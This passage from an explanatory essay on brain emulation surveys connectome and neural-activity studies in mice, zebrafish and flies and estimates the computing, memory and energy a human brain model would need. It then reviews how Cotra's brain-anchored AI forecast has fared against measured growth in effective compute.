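Earlier studies of small pieces of cortex had found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. Ding, Fahey and colleagues tested this across the MICrONS block in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), using 148 neurons with corrected axons and 4,811 recorded neurons that receive their signals. They measured similarity by how closely two neurons' responses rose and fell together over 250 video clips. The mouse had not seen all these clips, so they used a model to predict its responses. The actual recordings, which covered fewer clips, led to the same conclusions.

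Similar neurons might connect more often simply because their branches run close together. To rule this out, Ding and colleagues compared each neuron's partners with near misses, whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the neuron's axon without forming a synapse, and with neurons in the same area whose dendrites never came that close. The partners' responses were the most similar to the neuron's own, followed by those of the near misses. This held for connections within the primary visual cortex, within the higher areas and in both directions between them. Axons therefore tend to grow near similar neurons and to form synapses with the most similar of the neurons they pass.

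The rule is real but weak as a guide to any particular connection. In the primary visual cortex, an axon forms only about 1.1 synapses for every millimetre of dendrite within its reach, so most close encounters come to nothing. Among 6,608 connected pairs, similarity of response had a correlation of 0.032 with the size of the synapse, which neuroscientists use as a stand-in for its strength. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for:

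0.032² = about 0.001, or 0.1%

The effect is statistically clear across thousands of pairs, but it is so small that it is almost useless for estimating the strength of one synapse. Ding and colleagues consider their estimate of the wiring rule conservative, because some neurons counted as near misses must be real partners, connected through untraced branches. Better tracing could strengthen the evidence about which neurons connect, but it would do little for the link with synapse size, which they measured only in pairs already known to connect.

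A weak tendency for similar units to connect can still affect how well a whole network performs. Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images, and it developed such a tendency, about as strong as the mouse's. Removing the connections between similar units reduced the network's accuracy more than removing equally strong connections chosen at random.

The results also show the risk of relying on one piece of one brain. Previous studies had found that neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex tend to connect to neurons tuned to edges at a similar angle. Here, connected neurons in those layers were also tuned to similar angles, but so were unconnected ones, probably because this patch of cortex happens to favour certain angles.

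### A model that learned from recordings

The predicted responses came from a model that Wang, Fahey and colleagues describe in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025). They trained a shared core network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. The model's inputs were the video and the animal's behaviour, including eye movements, running speed and pupil size. For each new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the parts that adapt it to that animal's viewpoint, behaviour and individual neurons.

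Wang and colleagues scored the model by the correlation between predicted and real responses, divided by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings would allow. A perfect model would score 1. On ordinary video, the model's score for the typical neuron in a new mouse passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of recordings from that mouse, whereas models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. They then tested the model on types of image not used in training, such as still photographs, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. On the striped patches, it passed 0.55 with 16 minutes of recordings made while the mouse watched ordinary video, and models trained from scratch again needed more than an hour.

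In the MICrONS mouse, the model scored between 0.58 and 0.76 on new video, depending on the session. These are good scores for predicting how a mammal's neurons respond to new stimuli. The model learned entirely from recordings, without any information from the electron microscope.

From the model's fitted numbers, Wang and colleagues could identify which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. They were inferring structure from activity, as Ding and colleagues did with their wiring rule, whereas emulating a brain from its map requires inferring activity from structure.

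The model is a simulation by the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues. Its neurons do not send signals to each other, since each one takes its activity from the shared core. Switching one off would not affect the rest, while in a mouse it might change the activity of many others. A model built from wiring should predict that change, so interventions test the map better than new videos do.

### Forecasting the activity of a fish's brain

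The larval zebrafish is small and transparent, and is the only vertebrate in which researchers can record nearly the whole brain cell by cell. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) turned one such recording into a public forecasting test, *ZAPBench*. They held a six-day-old fish in place for two hours and projected moving patterns beneath it. Electrodes picked up the fish's attempts to swim, and in some tasks the patterns moved in response, as if the fish were really swimming. The recording covers 71,721 neurons, each measured about every 0.9 seconds.

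A forecasting model receives either 4 or 256 consecutive readings and predicts the next 32, or about 30 seconds of activity. It may also use information about what the fish is being shown. Lueckmann and colleagues used the first 70% of most tasks for training, the next 10% for choosing between models and the last 20% for the final test. They kept one task, in which each side of the fish's view turned light or dark, entirely for testing.

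Most models did better than repeating each neuron's recent average. A tougher baseline predicts each neuron's usual response to whatever is being shown at that moment. When models were given only four readings, 53 of 120 runs beat this baseline at the end of the 30 seconds. Models that combined information from different neurons had no clear advantage over those that treated each neuron separately. This may be because 71,721 neurons have about 5 billion possible connections, and two hours of data is too little to find the ones that matter. A connectome could help by ruling out most of the possible connections.

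The lowest errors so far are for predictions one reading ahead. *Aster* (2026), a paper on an automated research system of the same name, gives an average error of 0.0182, or 1.8% of a cell's baseline brightness, for the best model designed by people, which works directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain. Aster's own model matched it with about 1/190 of the computing. The paper lists a slightly lower error, 0.0176, for an AI system described by Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. This figure is doubtful because Aygün and colleagues report that their system beat the earlier models except when predicting one reading ahead. Nobody knows how low the error could go, since some of the brain's activity is random or depends on things that the experiment did not measure.

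None of these models used the fish's wiring. After the recording, the team imaged the same brain with an electron microscope, and in March 2025 specialists were correcting the automatic tracing. A preliminary alignment had matched about 45,000 cells in the recording to cells in the electron microscope images. By February 2026 the connectome had still not been released, and no study appears to have added it to the forecasts since, so it is still unknown whether a vertebrate's own connectome improves predictions of its brain activity.

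### A rehearsal in a simulated fish

Three of the Google researchers behind the benchmark have tried the idea on a simulated fish whose wiring they knew exactly. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) had a language model write and improve hundreds of programs to predict the activity of a 36-unit circuit that turns visual motion into swimming. They trained the programs on three patterns of motion and held back a fourth.

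Programs written without knowledge of the wiring predicted the familiar patterns almost perfectly but did much worse on the new one. The best of them relied on connections that the real circuit does not have. The researchers then supplied a list of the circuit's connections, without their strengths, and hints about how the circuit is organised. The best program from this second search predicted the new pattern far better. It also identified which connections excite and which inhibit, and its error in estimating how the units affect one another was more than 30 times smaller.

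This agrees with the fitted worm models, in which the wiring narrowed the possibilities and recordings supplied the connection strengths. But the simulated fish was an easy case. The researchers could observe every unit without noise, a thousand times a second. The real recording captures activity only about once a second and misses some cells on the underside of the brain. Since the program needed activity from all 36 units, the result supports using maps together with recordings, not instead of them.

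The simulation also showed that a forecasting benchmark like this one can rank a correct model of a brain below a crude one. When the researchers removed the visual input, even the true circuit predicted its own activity worse than a simple average did, because the circuit's activity dies away without input. The researchers propose giving models the activity of the sensory neurons, which a connectome can identify, and testing how well they predict the activity of the other neurons.

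### Maps are improving faster than recordings

The two paired datasets matter more because researchers cannot expect to record whole mammalian brains soon. MICrONS recorded about 0.1% of a mouse's neurons, and the largest optical recordings reach about 1.4%. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has simultaneously captured individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

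In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that a dollar spent on expansion microscopy bought about a billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in 2015 and 100 billion in 2024. The amount of data from electrical recordings doubles about every seven years, or grows by a factor of 2.4 over the same period. The gap is smaller if optical methods are included. Zanichelli and colleagues, who count both the number of neurons and how often each is sampled, estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Optical recording is still limited because light scatters in living tissue and heats it, whereas many microscopes can image dead tissue at once.

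Faster mapping will not be enough if the maps leave out information that modellers need. According to Kording and colleagues, electron microscope images cannot even show whether a synapse is active or silent.

### From images to neuron parameters

Kording and colleagues propose to train a machine-learning system to estimate the missing quantities from better images. They call it a compiler, after the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. It would take a map that includes each cell's shape and the identity and arrangement of its molecules, plus information about the condition of the tissue. From these it would estimate the numbers a simulation needs, such as the strength and timing of each synapse and how easily current flows through each part of a neuron. It would give each number as a range of probable values, because synapses that look alike can behave differently.

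To train the compiler, researchers would measure how individual synapses and neurons in pieces of tissue respond to drugs, light or electrical stimulation, then image the same cells with molecular labels. Kording and colleagues think this would require testing hundreds of types of synapse and cell, each in several states and under several interventions, but not recording every circuit. If the compiler learned how these components work, modellers could apply it to any brain with a suitable map.

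They want researchers to agree on the tests and publish them in advance, at three levels:

| Level | What the compiler must predict | Test on cases left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | Size and timing of the response, including its randomness and short-term changes | Drugs, and changes in transmitter release |
| Neuron | How readily the cell fires, and how it adapts | New cell types, and drugs that act on ion channels |
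| Circuit | Changes in the activity of many neurons | New interventions, such as stimulation with light |

Kording and colleagues would first run a complete trial in the retina, where it is possible to control the light that enters, record the spikes that leave and identify most of the cell types. If the method fails there, they accept that the programme has failed. In the worm, whose wiring is already known, researchers could instead measure how much the molecular labels add.

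In some types of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial part of the response, which is some evidence that the method could work. But Kording and colleagues also list serious doubts about it. A preserved brain may not show how recent activity or neuromodulation had altered its synapses, and the number of receptors in a synapse does not determine its strength. The method might work in circuits with standard parts but fail in the more varied mammalian cortex. Small errors could also build up across a large circuit, so they expect to correct the finished model with some recordings, such as average activity levels. Their frankness about these doubts is more notable because several of them, including Payne and Shiu, work on brain mapping or emulation.

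Nobody has the data to train such a system. Existing connectomes mostly lack molecular labels, and the experiments that measure synapses precisely have covered too few synapses. MICrONS has recordings of neurons responding to films, but no measurements of the currents at individual synapses. Kording and colleagues also blame incentives, since producing large, standardised, shared datasets does little for the careers of researchers in a single laboratory. They suggest a dedicated institute, consortium or company to produce them.

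### The result that would settle the question

Success in the retina would be encouraging but would not show that structure can replace recordings in the cortex. A test in the cortex would need two teams. The first would record a block of mouse cortex, including its inhibitory neurons, while the mouse watched videos and the team switched selected neurons on and off. It would then map the same block with molecular labels. The second team would receive only the map and the signals that entered the block from outside. It would set every parameter with a compiler trained on other mice and publish its predictions before seeing the recordings.

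Structure could replace recording if these predictions matched the real responses of individual neurons about as closely as repeated measurements match each other. They would also have to be more accurate than predictions from the same model with shuffled wiring and equal tuning, and from a version that gave every neuron the average properties of its type. On new videos, a fair comparison would be Wang and colleagues' model after half an hour of recordings from the same mouse. The predictions about switching neurons off would be the most informative, because a model without connections cannot make them.

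A partial success is easier to imagine. The map might work once modellers add recordings from about 1% of the neurons. That could be enough for a mouse, since 1% of its brain is 700,000 neurons and the best methods already record about a million, but 1% of a human brain is 860 million.

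## How much computing a brain model needs

Modellers who knew every connection and synaptic strength in a brain would still need a computer fast enough to run the model. Carlsmith's range for the computing needed to match a human brain's abilities, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how many synapses people have. A complete map supplies that number, so it ought to narrow the estimate. The fruit fly is the best animal to try this on, because researchers have mapped its whole brain.

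### The fly calculation

FlyWire records about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> synapses between proofread neurons. Suppose that each receives 1 to 10 spikes a second, and that a computer spends 1 to 100 FLOP on each spike, the same cost that Carlsmith allows:

- Low: 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> × 1 × 1 = 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP/s
- High: 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> × 10 × 100 = 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s

This assumes that the computer works on a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Many simulators instead update every synapse at every time step, usually 0.1 milliseconds. Each synapse is then updated 10,000 times a second, and with the same number of operations per update, the total is 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s.

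The highest figure is a million times the lowest. The map constrains only the number of synapses, and only loosely, since the software detected 130 million in all. The rest of the range depends on how often neurons fire, how much detail the model includes and how the simulator is written.

This uncertainty hardly matters for the fly, because one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, performs about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s in ordinary arithmetic, which on paper covers the whole range. For the human brain, which has 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses by one common estimate, the same assumptions give a range of 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, or between three and 2.5 million H100s.

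The amount of computing a brain model needs depends heavily on how the simulator works. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran Shiu's fly model on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which pass signals only when neurons spike. They combined all the contacts between the same two neurons, reducing 50 million synapses to 15 million connections. When they stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons, only a few hundred of the 140,000 neurons became active. If 300 neurons fired 50 times a second, their spikes would cross about 1.6 million connections a second, whereas updating every connection every 0.1 milliseconds would take 150 billion updates a second. The chips ran the model orders of magnitude faster than conventional hardware did, and the advantage grew as activity became sparser.

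Nobody has mapped a human brain, so even its number of synapses is uncertain. Wang, Theilman and colleagues cite 1,000 trillion, while two recent human-scale simulations used 47.8 trillion and 100 trillion. Maps of small brains have therefore done little to narrow the estimate for humans.

### How much detail each neuron needs

The fly calculation also leaves out the computing needed to update the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues summarise how much this takes for several common models. The figure for five compartments comes from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *Data Repository* (2026), which holds the data files behind their survey. The last column multiplies each figure by 86 billion neurons and leaves out the synapses.

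| Neuron model | What it represents | FLOP per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for a human brain's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | A voltage and a threshold | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Izhikevich | A voltage and a recovery variable, which allow bursts of spikes | 10 to 40, or thousands for high accuracy | 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> and up |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Currents through ion channels | Hundreds to over 1,000 | Roughly 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
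| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | The same, with a little of the neuron's shape | About 3,450 | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

Published estimates of the computing needed vary even for a single model. The survey's estimates for a mouse brain start at about 300 FLOP per millisecond for a point neuron, far above the 4 to 40 in the first row. At the other extreme of detail, modellers can simulate the individual atoms of an ion channel, but for a few microseconds at most, which rules out simulating a whole neuron this way. Zanichelli and colleagues think that only experiments can show how much detail is enough.

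The best-known argument that each neuron takes a lot of computing to model comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020, published in *Neuron* in 2021). They fed varied patterns of synaptic input to a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. This took a network with seven layers, whereas an integrate-and-fire neuron needs a network with only one hidden unit. The seven layers are equivalent to about 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons, according to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the brain research centre in Jerusalem where the work was done.

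The artificial network needs much less computing than the model it imitates, so the result reduces the computing needed by anyone who wants this much detail. According to a summary of the preprint on Numenta's forum, the network runs about 2,000 times faster than the model, and Beniaguev's later *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) describes it as "highly computationally efficient". The result is therefore not a reason to multiply Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s by 600 to 900, which would give nearly 10<sup>18</sup>.

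The multiplication also assumes that the brain's abilities depend on everything a neuron can do. Beniaguev and his colleagues showed how complicated one cell's response to its inputs can be, but ELSC leaves the question of how much of that complexity the brain uses to future work. A smaller network than one that reproduces a cell's every spike might be enough to replace the cell's role in, say, recognising a face. A layer 5 pyramidal cell is also among the most elaborate neurons in the brain. About 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons lie outside the cortex, and most of those are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each.

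### Two scenarios for a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost of running a human brain model in two scenarios. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades in a fixed way. The more detailed one uses five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, and synapses that grow weaker or stronger for up to a few seconds with repeated use. The total for the detailed scenario is 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s:

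| Part | Number | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 3.45 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Synapses | 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

Synapses account for 98% of the computation. Each update takes about 8 FLOP, but the simulator updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. Cortical neurons fire about one to five times a second on average, so nearly all these updates occur when no spike has arrived.

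An event-driven simulator avoids this waste. Between spikes, the state of such a synapse decays along a known curve, so the computer can wait for the next spike and work out the current state in one step of about 100 FLOP. The memo that compared dates for emulation and AI calculates the saving. At one spike a second, the cost of each synapse falls from 80,000 FLOP/s to 100, and the total becomes:

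1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 100 + 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> = about 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

The synapses now need 800 times less computing, but the whole model needs only 44 times less, because Hodgkin–Huxley neurons change continuously and must still be updated at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven methods to save several orders of magnitude even in this scenario. But their own estimate of the computing the neurons need limits the saving to a factor of about 47, unless modellers also find a way to update the neurons with less computing. Very active networks would save less.

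The memo's final range is 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. To reach it, the memo doubles the starting total to allow for long-term plasticity, adds the overhead of delivering spikes, and assumes less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do about twice as many operations a second.

Plasticity accounts for a surprisingly small share of the computing a brain model needs. If a synapse changes only when spikes arrive close together, the extra work comes to about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Tracking the calcium inside every synapse takes more computing, but would probably only double the total. Finding the right rules for plasticity is a harder problem, because nobody knows them. The survey's scenarios leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulation and glia, and there is no good estimate of how much computing the last two would add. A model with hundreds of compartments per neuron would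 also need far more computing than one with five. The 2008 emulation roadmap covered so many levels of detail that its estimates ran from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s.

All these figures are for running a finished model. Modellers first have to fit it to data, which means running it many times, and Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much computing this takes. In an example from Bossard and colleagues, a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex takes about six days on 120 processors to produce ten minutes of activity. Trying 100 settings one after another would take more than a year and a half.

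### Memory and data movement

FLOP/s measures arithmetic, but a brain model does very little arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. In the detailed scenario, a synapse's state takes up about 16 bytes, so 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). If the simulator reads all of it 10,000 times a second, it moves 27,000 petabytes every second. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes in its fast memory and can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second. The table uses the memo's assumptions to show how many H100s each requirement would take for a human brain in real time:

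| Requirement | Every synapse updated every 0.1 ms, no long-term plasticity | Event-driven, with long-term plasticity and lower precision |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | about 5,000 |
| Holding the synapses in memory | 34,000 | about 40,000 |
| Reading and writing memory | about 9 million | roughly 12,000 to 36,000 at one spike a second |

Reading memory is by far the largest requirement in the first column. Event-driven methods remove most of the reading, but the chips must still store the synapses, and plasticity adds to the data stored for each one. The number of chips then depends on memory capacity. At three spikes a second, reading could become the limit again, because spikes arrive at scattered addresses and chips fetch scattered data slowly. The memo's central case is 20,000 chips, costing about $40,000 an hour, but it assumes that many of the weakest synapses can be discarded,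 which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model.

Hardware trends have widened the gap between how fast computers calculate and how much data they can store and move. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has tripled about every two years, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they exchange data 1.4-fold over the same period. Between Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan, a US supercomputer of 2024, processing power grew about 42,400-fold and memory about 540-fold. A forecast that extends the trend in FLOP/s will therefore set too early a date for when a machine can run a brain model.

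At the Jülich research centre in Germany, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues simulated the circuit under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses (*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, 2026). They used four processors that keep data close at hand, in a small store of fast memory beside each core. The model ran at 22.7 times real-time speed, a record for this circuit. With twice as many processors, it slowed to 15.6 times real-time speed at best. Updating the neurons took less time than any other stage, so more arithmetic capacity would not have helped much.

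The processors used about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse. At that rate, a human brain's synapses would need:

1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> spikes per second × 1.3 × 10<sup>-8</sup> joules = about 2.2 megawatts

A brain runs on about 20 watts. The real gap in power use between a brain and a human-sized model would probably be larger, since the model's spikes would have to travel between thousands of processors.

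Distance also limits speed. To run in real time with 0.1-millisecond steps, the whole machine has to finish each step and exchange its spikes within 100 microseconds. At 100 times real time, it would have one microsecond, about the time a message takes to make one hop across a modern supercomputer's network. A human emulation on hardware like this might run a few times faster than a person, but not hundreds of times.

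### Mouse and human scale on supercomputers

In November 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute presented a model of a mouse's entire cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part, told the technology site GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that one second of brain activity takes up to 32 seconds to compute, though detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower than real time.

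In the largest run so far, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026, *CerebroSim*) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A Chinese team had already simulated the same number of neurons in 2024, with 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 graphics chips.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Speed | Where the wiring came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
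| Fly brain, Wang, Theilman and colleagues | 140,000 | 50 million | Orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware | A connectome |
| Patch of cortex, Schöfmann and colleagues | 77,000 | 300 million | 22.7 times faster than real time | Random, with averages from rats and cats |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 times slower | Databases of cell types and of links between regions |
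| Human scale, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | About 120 times slower | Brain scans |
| CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not reported | Brain scans for links between regions, random for individual synapses |

Both simulations used only a small fraction of their supercomputers' capacity for arithmetic. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, about 1.1% of its nodes' peak. The mouse model reached an estimated 7.31 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, less than 2% of Fugaku's capacity. In CerebroSim, the average message between processes was only 357 bytes, whereas the network works best with packets of several thousand bytes.

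The mouse run also gives a rough idea of how much computing fine detail takes. If its reported speed and FLOP/s describe the same run, each simulated second of brain activity took about 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, or 26 billion per neuron. The five-compartment model needs about 3.5 million FLOP per neuron for each second. If computing grows only with the number of neurons, a human brain model as detailed as the mouse model would need about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s to run in real time, though a more efficient program might need less.

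These teams mostly measured the performance of their software. Feng and colleagues report how well the program uses additional nodes, how much memory it saves and how long it runs, which was about 2,900 seconds for the main computation. They do not report how much simulated time that covered. They assumed most of the biology and used synapses that never change. They gave each small volume of the brain a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and set the strength of connections between volumes using a type of MRI scan that traces nerve fibres. Inside each volume they used a standard circuit of integrate-and-fire neurons, with connection strengths and delays drawn at random.

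One of their methods for saving memory depends on this randomness. Instead of storing a synapse, the program regenerates it from the same random seed each time a spike needs it. In tests on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method would not work for a measured connectome, whose synapses follow no formula, or for a brain that learns. An emulation of a real brain would therefore need much more memory than a random network of the same size.

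### Human scale without human function

A network of 86 billion neurons with entirely random wiring could score about as well as CerebroSim on speed and scaling. Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four small volumes, under normal and epileptic conditions, to see whether the activity looked realistic. The normal version fired more steadily, as they expected. They did not test whether the model could see, remember or speak, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals in brain scans. Even a good match would not identify the mechanism, because many different causes can produce the same large-scale signals, as Bossard and colleagues point out.

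Headlines have overstated what brain simulations can do before. In 2011, Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* reported a simulation of a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses on 147,456 processors, and the full headline added "all of the Cat Brain". The simulation had roughly as many neurons as a cat's cortex, but nobody claimed that it could behave like a cat. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong, and that the mouse cortex model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, among other things. He also thinks that a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. The fly models are much smaller but have far better evidence behind them, because researchers checked their predictions in living animals.

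### What the figures bound

If a human emulation running at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s could do a person's work, that would prove that 10<sup>18</sup> is enough, but not that it is necessary. Simulating the thousands of transistors in a pocket calculator as it adds two numbers takes thousands of operations or more, but a computer can add the numbers directly in one. Likewise, an emulation has to reproduce internal causal processes that Carlsmith's tasks may not require.

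The detailed scenario needs 14,000 times as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and the event-driven version needs 300 to 1,000 times as much. Neither figure is evidence against that estimate. The simplest event-driven models, which use integrate-and-fire neurons, need roughly 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s at one spike a second. That is within Carlsmith's range but only weakly confirms it, because his main method is based on counting the same spikes and synapses.

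Experiments could still make the upper figures more useful. If models with simple neurons reproduced what a fly or a mouse does across many tests, there would be less reason to include hundreds of compartments per neuron in a human model. For now, a forecaster who replaced the 10<sup>15</sup> in Cotra's calculation with the figure for the detailed emulation would make the dates from her neural-network anchors about 20 years later, without having learned anything about how much computing the brain's abilities require.

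## How forecasts anchored on the brain have fared

Cotra's 2020 forecast gave even odds of transformative AI by 2052, so it is too early to say whether the date was right. Its inputs are easier to judge because there are now six years of data on how fast AI developers gained computing power and learned to use it better. In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used such data to review the forecast. He thinks Cotra understood what would drive AI progress better than most of her critics did, but that her date was about 20 years too late. The 20-year figure comes from comparing her date with current forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s and could also be wrong. Cotra had moved her own date to 2040 by 2022.

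### Growth in effective compute

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a successor to Cotra's model. It uses the same measure, effective compute, but also lets AI speed up AI research, which by Alexander's account moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data, and Alexander applied most of the results to Cotra as well:

| Growth per year | Forecasters' assumptions | Epoch AI's data, as Crox used them |
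|---|---|---|
| Physical computing | about 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | about 2.4 times | 10.7 times |

Alexander writes that the forecasters expected 3.6-fold annual growth. This looks like a mistake, since 3.6 is the measured growth in physical computing. The forecasters' own assumptions multiply to about 2.4-fold annual growth, so their error was larger than he says.

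He blames the error mainly on algorithms. In orders of magnitude, algorithms account for a little over half of the gap in the table, and physical computing for the rest. Newer data give physical computing a larger share. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The table somewhat understates the growth Cotra forecast in physical computing, because it uses her rates for 2025 onwards and she had allowed for a faster rise in spending before then. Alexander thinks both forecasters came close on spending and on the price of computing.

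These forecasts left out the length of training runs. Developers have been training each model for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to this. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, training computation would grow about 2.9 times a year instead of five, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

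### The input Cotra studied least

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her chief source was a 2020 study of image-classification programs by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six leading designs from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the breakthrough system of 2012. The best needed 44 times less, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

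Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that many researchers were trying directly to improve on a clear benchmark in image classification, whereas nobody could measure progress on a transformative model that did not exist. This was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet was by then an easy task, one where researchers had already made the obvious improvements, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between such tasks and hard ones.

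Several estimates now put the gain at about three times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a gain of about four times a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied what it costs to run models on benchmarks. They looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and found a gain of about three times a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

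The figure is less settled than this agreement suggests. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that the standard estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. For 2023 to 2025, it looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far, and found gains of 16 to 60 times a year. These gains measure how little computation a developer needs to repeat what others have already done, which may be much easier than doing it first. They should probably get less weight in forecasts of when AI will reach a new level of ability.

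### Would a better brain estimate have helped?

Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to Cotra's target at about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold increase in effective compute. At a steady rate of growth, the time needed is:

years = 12 ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(growth per year)

| Growth per year | Assumption | Years needed | Date, from 2020 | Effect of a hundredfold change in the training requirement |
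|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | The forecasters' inputs | 31.6 | 2052 | 5.3 years |
| 3.6 times | The expected rate as Alexander gives it | 21.6 | 2042 | 3.6 years |
| 5.6 times | The forecasters' inputs, with algorithms corrected | 16.0 | 2036 | 2.7 years |
| 10.7 times | Epoch AI's data | 11.7 | 2032 | 1.9 years |

The first row matches Cotra's own median, which is another reason to think she expected growth of about 2.4 times a year. The match is partly luck, because her growth rates changed over time.

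The last column also shows the effect of a hundredfold change in the brain-compute estimate on the lifetime anchor, where the training requirement is proportional to the brain's FLOP/s. The neural-network anchors are more sensitive because a larger model also needs more data. For them, a hundredfold change in the estimate changes the training requirement about 4,000-fold, which moves the date by 9.5 years at the forecasters' rate of growth and by 3.5 years at the measured rate.

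Correcting the growth rate alone would have fixed Cotra's forecast. Her estimate of the brain's computing power also mattered, but no plausible correction to it would have been enough. To move the date from 2052 to 2032 without changing the growth rate, she would have had to lower that estimate about 17,000-fold, to below 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, which is less than a hundredth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

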